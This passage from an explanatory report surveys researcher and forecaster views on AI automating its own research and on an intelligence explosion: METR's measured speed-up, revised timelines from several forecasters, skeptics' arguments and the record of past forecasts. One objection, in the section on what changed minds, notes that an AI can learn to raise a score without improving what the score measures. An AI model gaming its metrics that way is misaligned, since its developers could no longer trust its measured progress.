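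Seventeen researchers described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas AI models tend to learn what is typical.

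Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through gradual improvements. Those at universities more often thought automation would take conceptual breakthroughs. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student and a company researcher who expected the change to be "much more gradual" than people imagine.

Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one objection after another. Some academics said their colleagues look down on the subject, and one mentioned the risk of being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Participants also pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that companies have a reason to impress investors. These explanations could all be true, so the split between company researchers and academics is poor evidence about which group is right.

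The sample probably overrepresents people with a strong interest in the subject. The team invited 182 researchers. It found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The team's definition of an intelligence explosion set no time limit, so a researcher could expect one without expecting a sharp break.

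### Forecasts before and after METR's assessment

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic has given a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI could exist without progress becoming three times as fast if it built its successor no faster than people would have.

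The largest recent changes in forecasts followed METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the contributors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. Roughly, they mean AI good enough that a company, if it had to choose, would prefer a research staff consisting only of AIs to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" before 2028.

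A sharp break could start with a superhuman AI researcher. If AI then surpassed top experts at nearly everything before 2028, less than a year would separate the two events, so the second forecast would come close to describing a sharp break.

Christiano, who had long defended the gradualist side, now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, meaning AI systems "much better than humans at almost everything" (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, had just changed his own mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date forward, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026).

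| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | August 2026: 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | 2023: 15% chance by 2030 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Early 2026: superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
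| Sentinel | Superhuman AI in 2031 | Superhuman AI in about 2028 |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If Christiano thought there was an even chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent superintelligence within the year, his overall probability would fall from one in three to one in six. A slowdown would also make it impossible to check the original forecast.

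### What changed their minds?

The AI Futures Project calculated that AI's help alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Dividing METR's twofold speed-up by the 1.2-fold speed-up Anthropic might have managed without AI gives about the same number. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model.

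The group then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave a date between July and September 2027. Extending the gains that employees report from using AI gave mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gave late 2027. When the group kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

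These dates are fairly close together, but most of the methods rely on information from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The group also could not determine why its model failed to predict the speed-up. If the model has the wrong structure, selecting the runs that happen to fit will not fix that.

Patel was also impressed by AI's progress in mathematics. He argues that AI's weakness at asking deep questions matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want whatever improves their models. An AI that tries thousands of combinations of existing ideas could therefore be extremely useful. His example is the transformer, which a researcher friend of his believes people could have invented two years earlier from ideas already known.

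Cindy Wu objected that someone first has to define a good measure of progress, because an AI can learn to raise a score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. This answers part of the objection, but a good measure is not enough on its own, since the agents in Epoch AI's experiment had a clear score to improve and still fell far short of the human invention.

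### Who was not persuaded?

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives ten years of progress in six months as an example of such an explosion, and says the evidence is too weak to be confident that the feedback loop would continue for so long. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50%.

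Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to keep improving before then. By the end of 2027, he expects it to beat any video game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He still gives full automation a high probability for such a drastic event, and he and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan for it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who calls himself a moderate, distrusts the mood inside AI companies. In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), written before METR's assessment, he argues that San Francisco's competitive AI culture "amplifies any AI concern." He says employees were already anxious about AI a year earlier, and that seeing thousands of agents at work was bound to make them more anxious. He also recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. This is a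 good reason to discount the companies' mood, but it does not explain the measurements.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if there weren't something close to one by the end of 2028, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, and he thinks many of them are reacting late to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

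### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Most forecasts made in 2025 expected too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. The table combines results from Todd with one from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

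| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of programming tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
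| Annual revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

(The revenue figures are annual rates based on recent sales.)

The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI solved one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

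Forecasters may still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. In June 2026, the median expert on a panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. In April, AI could already complete three-hour tasks at that success rate. If that length doubles every 131 days, the recent pace for METR's usual measure, it would grow from three hours to eight in about six months.

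*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the main exception. It describes a takeoff during 2027, which the group considered the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75%, a pace at which a year of events in the scenario takes 16 months. But by the group's own calculation, the speed-up that METR measured is five months ahead of the scenario.

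Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. By January 2026 he had pushed the scenario's timeline back to 2030, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April his median date for the full automation of programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), barely changed the group's dates, and the large change came in November. The latest date will probably move again.

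The errors in the broad surveys were mostly in one direction, but they are not independent evidence. Todd says a major reason for his own errors was that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, which made many forecasts too low. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on employment or output by now.

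### How much should these opinions count?

The November forecasters reached similar conclusions, but their forecasts are closely connected. Most of them responded to METR's assessment, and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence behind it. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on his essay. The formula for AI agents that think alike applies to people too. If the errors of five forecasters had a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, their forecasts would be worth about as much as those of 1.2 independent forecasters.

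The answer also depends on who is asked. People who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to become AI forecasters or join AI companies. Superforecasters are less subject to this selection effect, but they know less about AI and have underestimated it the most. METR's pilot had only eight experts, so inviting one or two different people could have changed the median considerably.

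Many of these people also have something to gain. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) cites Anthropic's planned share sale as one reason for caution. The AI Futures Project and Christiano want companies to pause or slow down, and short timelines make that case more urgent. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave his forecast as a private citizen. Academics can have the opposite incentive if their colleagues reward skepticism. These incentives don't make a forecast wrong, and they don't always predict it. Erdil works at Google DeepMind but does not expect an explosion.

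The hardest problem in judging these forecasts is that there has never been an intelligence explosion, so nobody has a record of predicting one. Forecasters have to be judged on other questions, such as benchmark scores. When Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later, even though the two groups disagreed completely about what would happen once AI took over the research.
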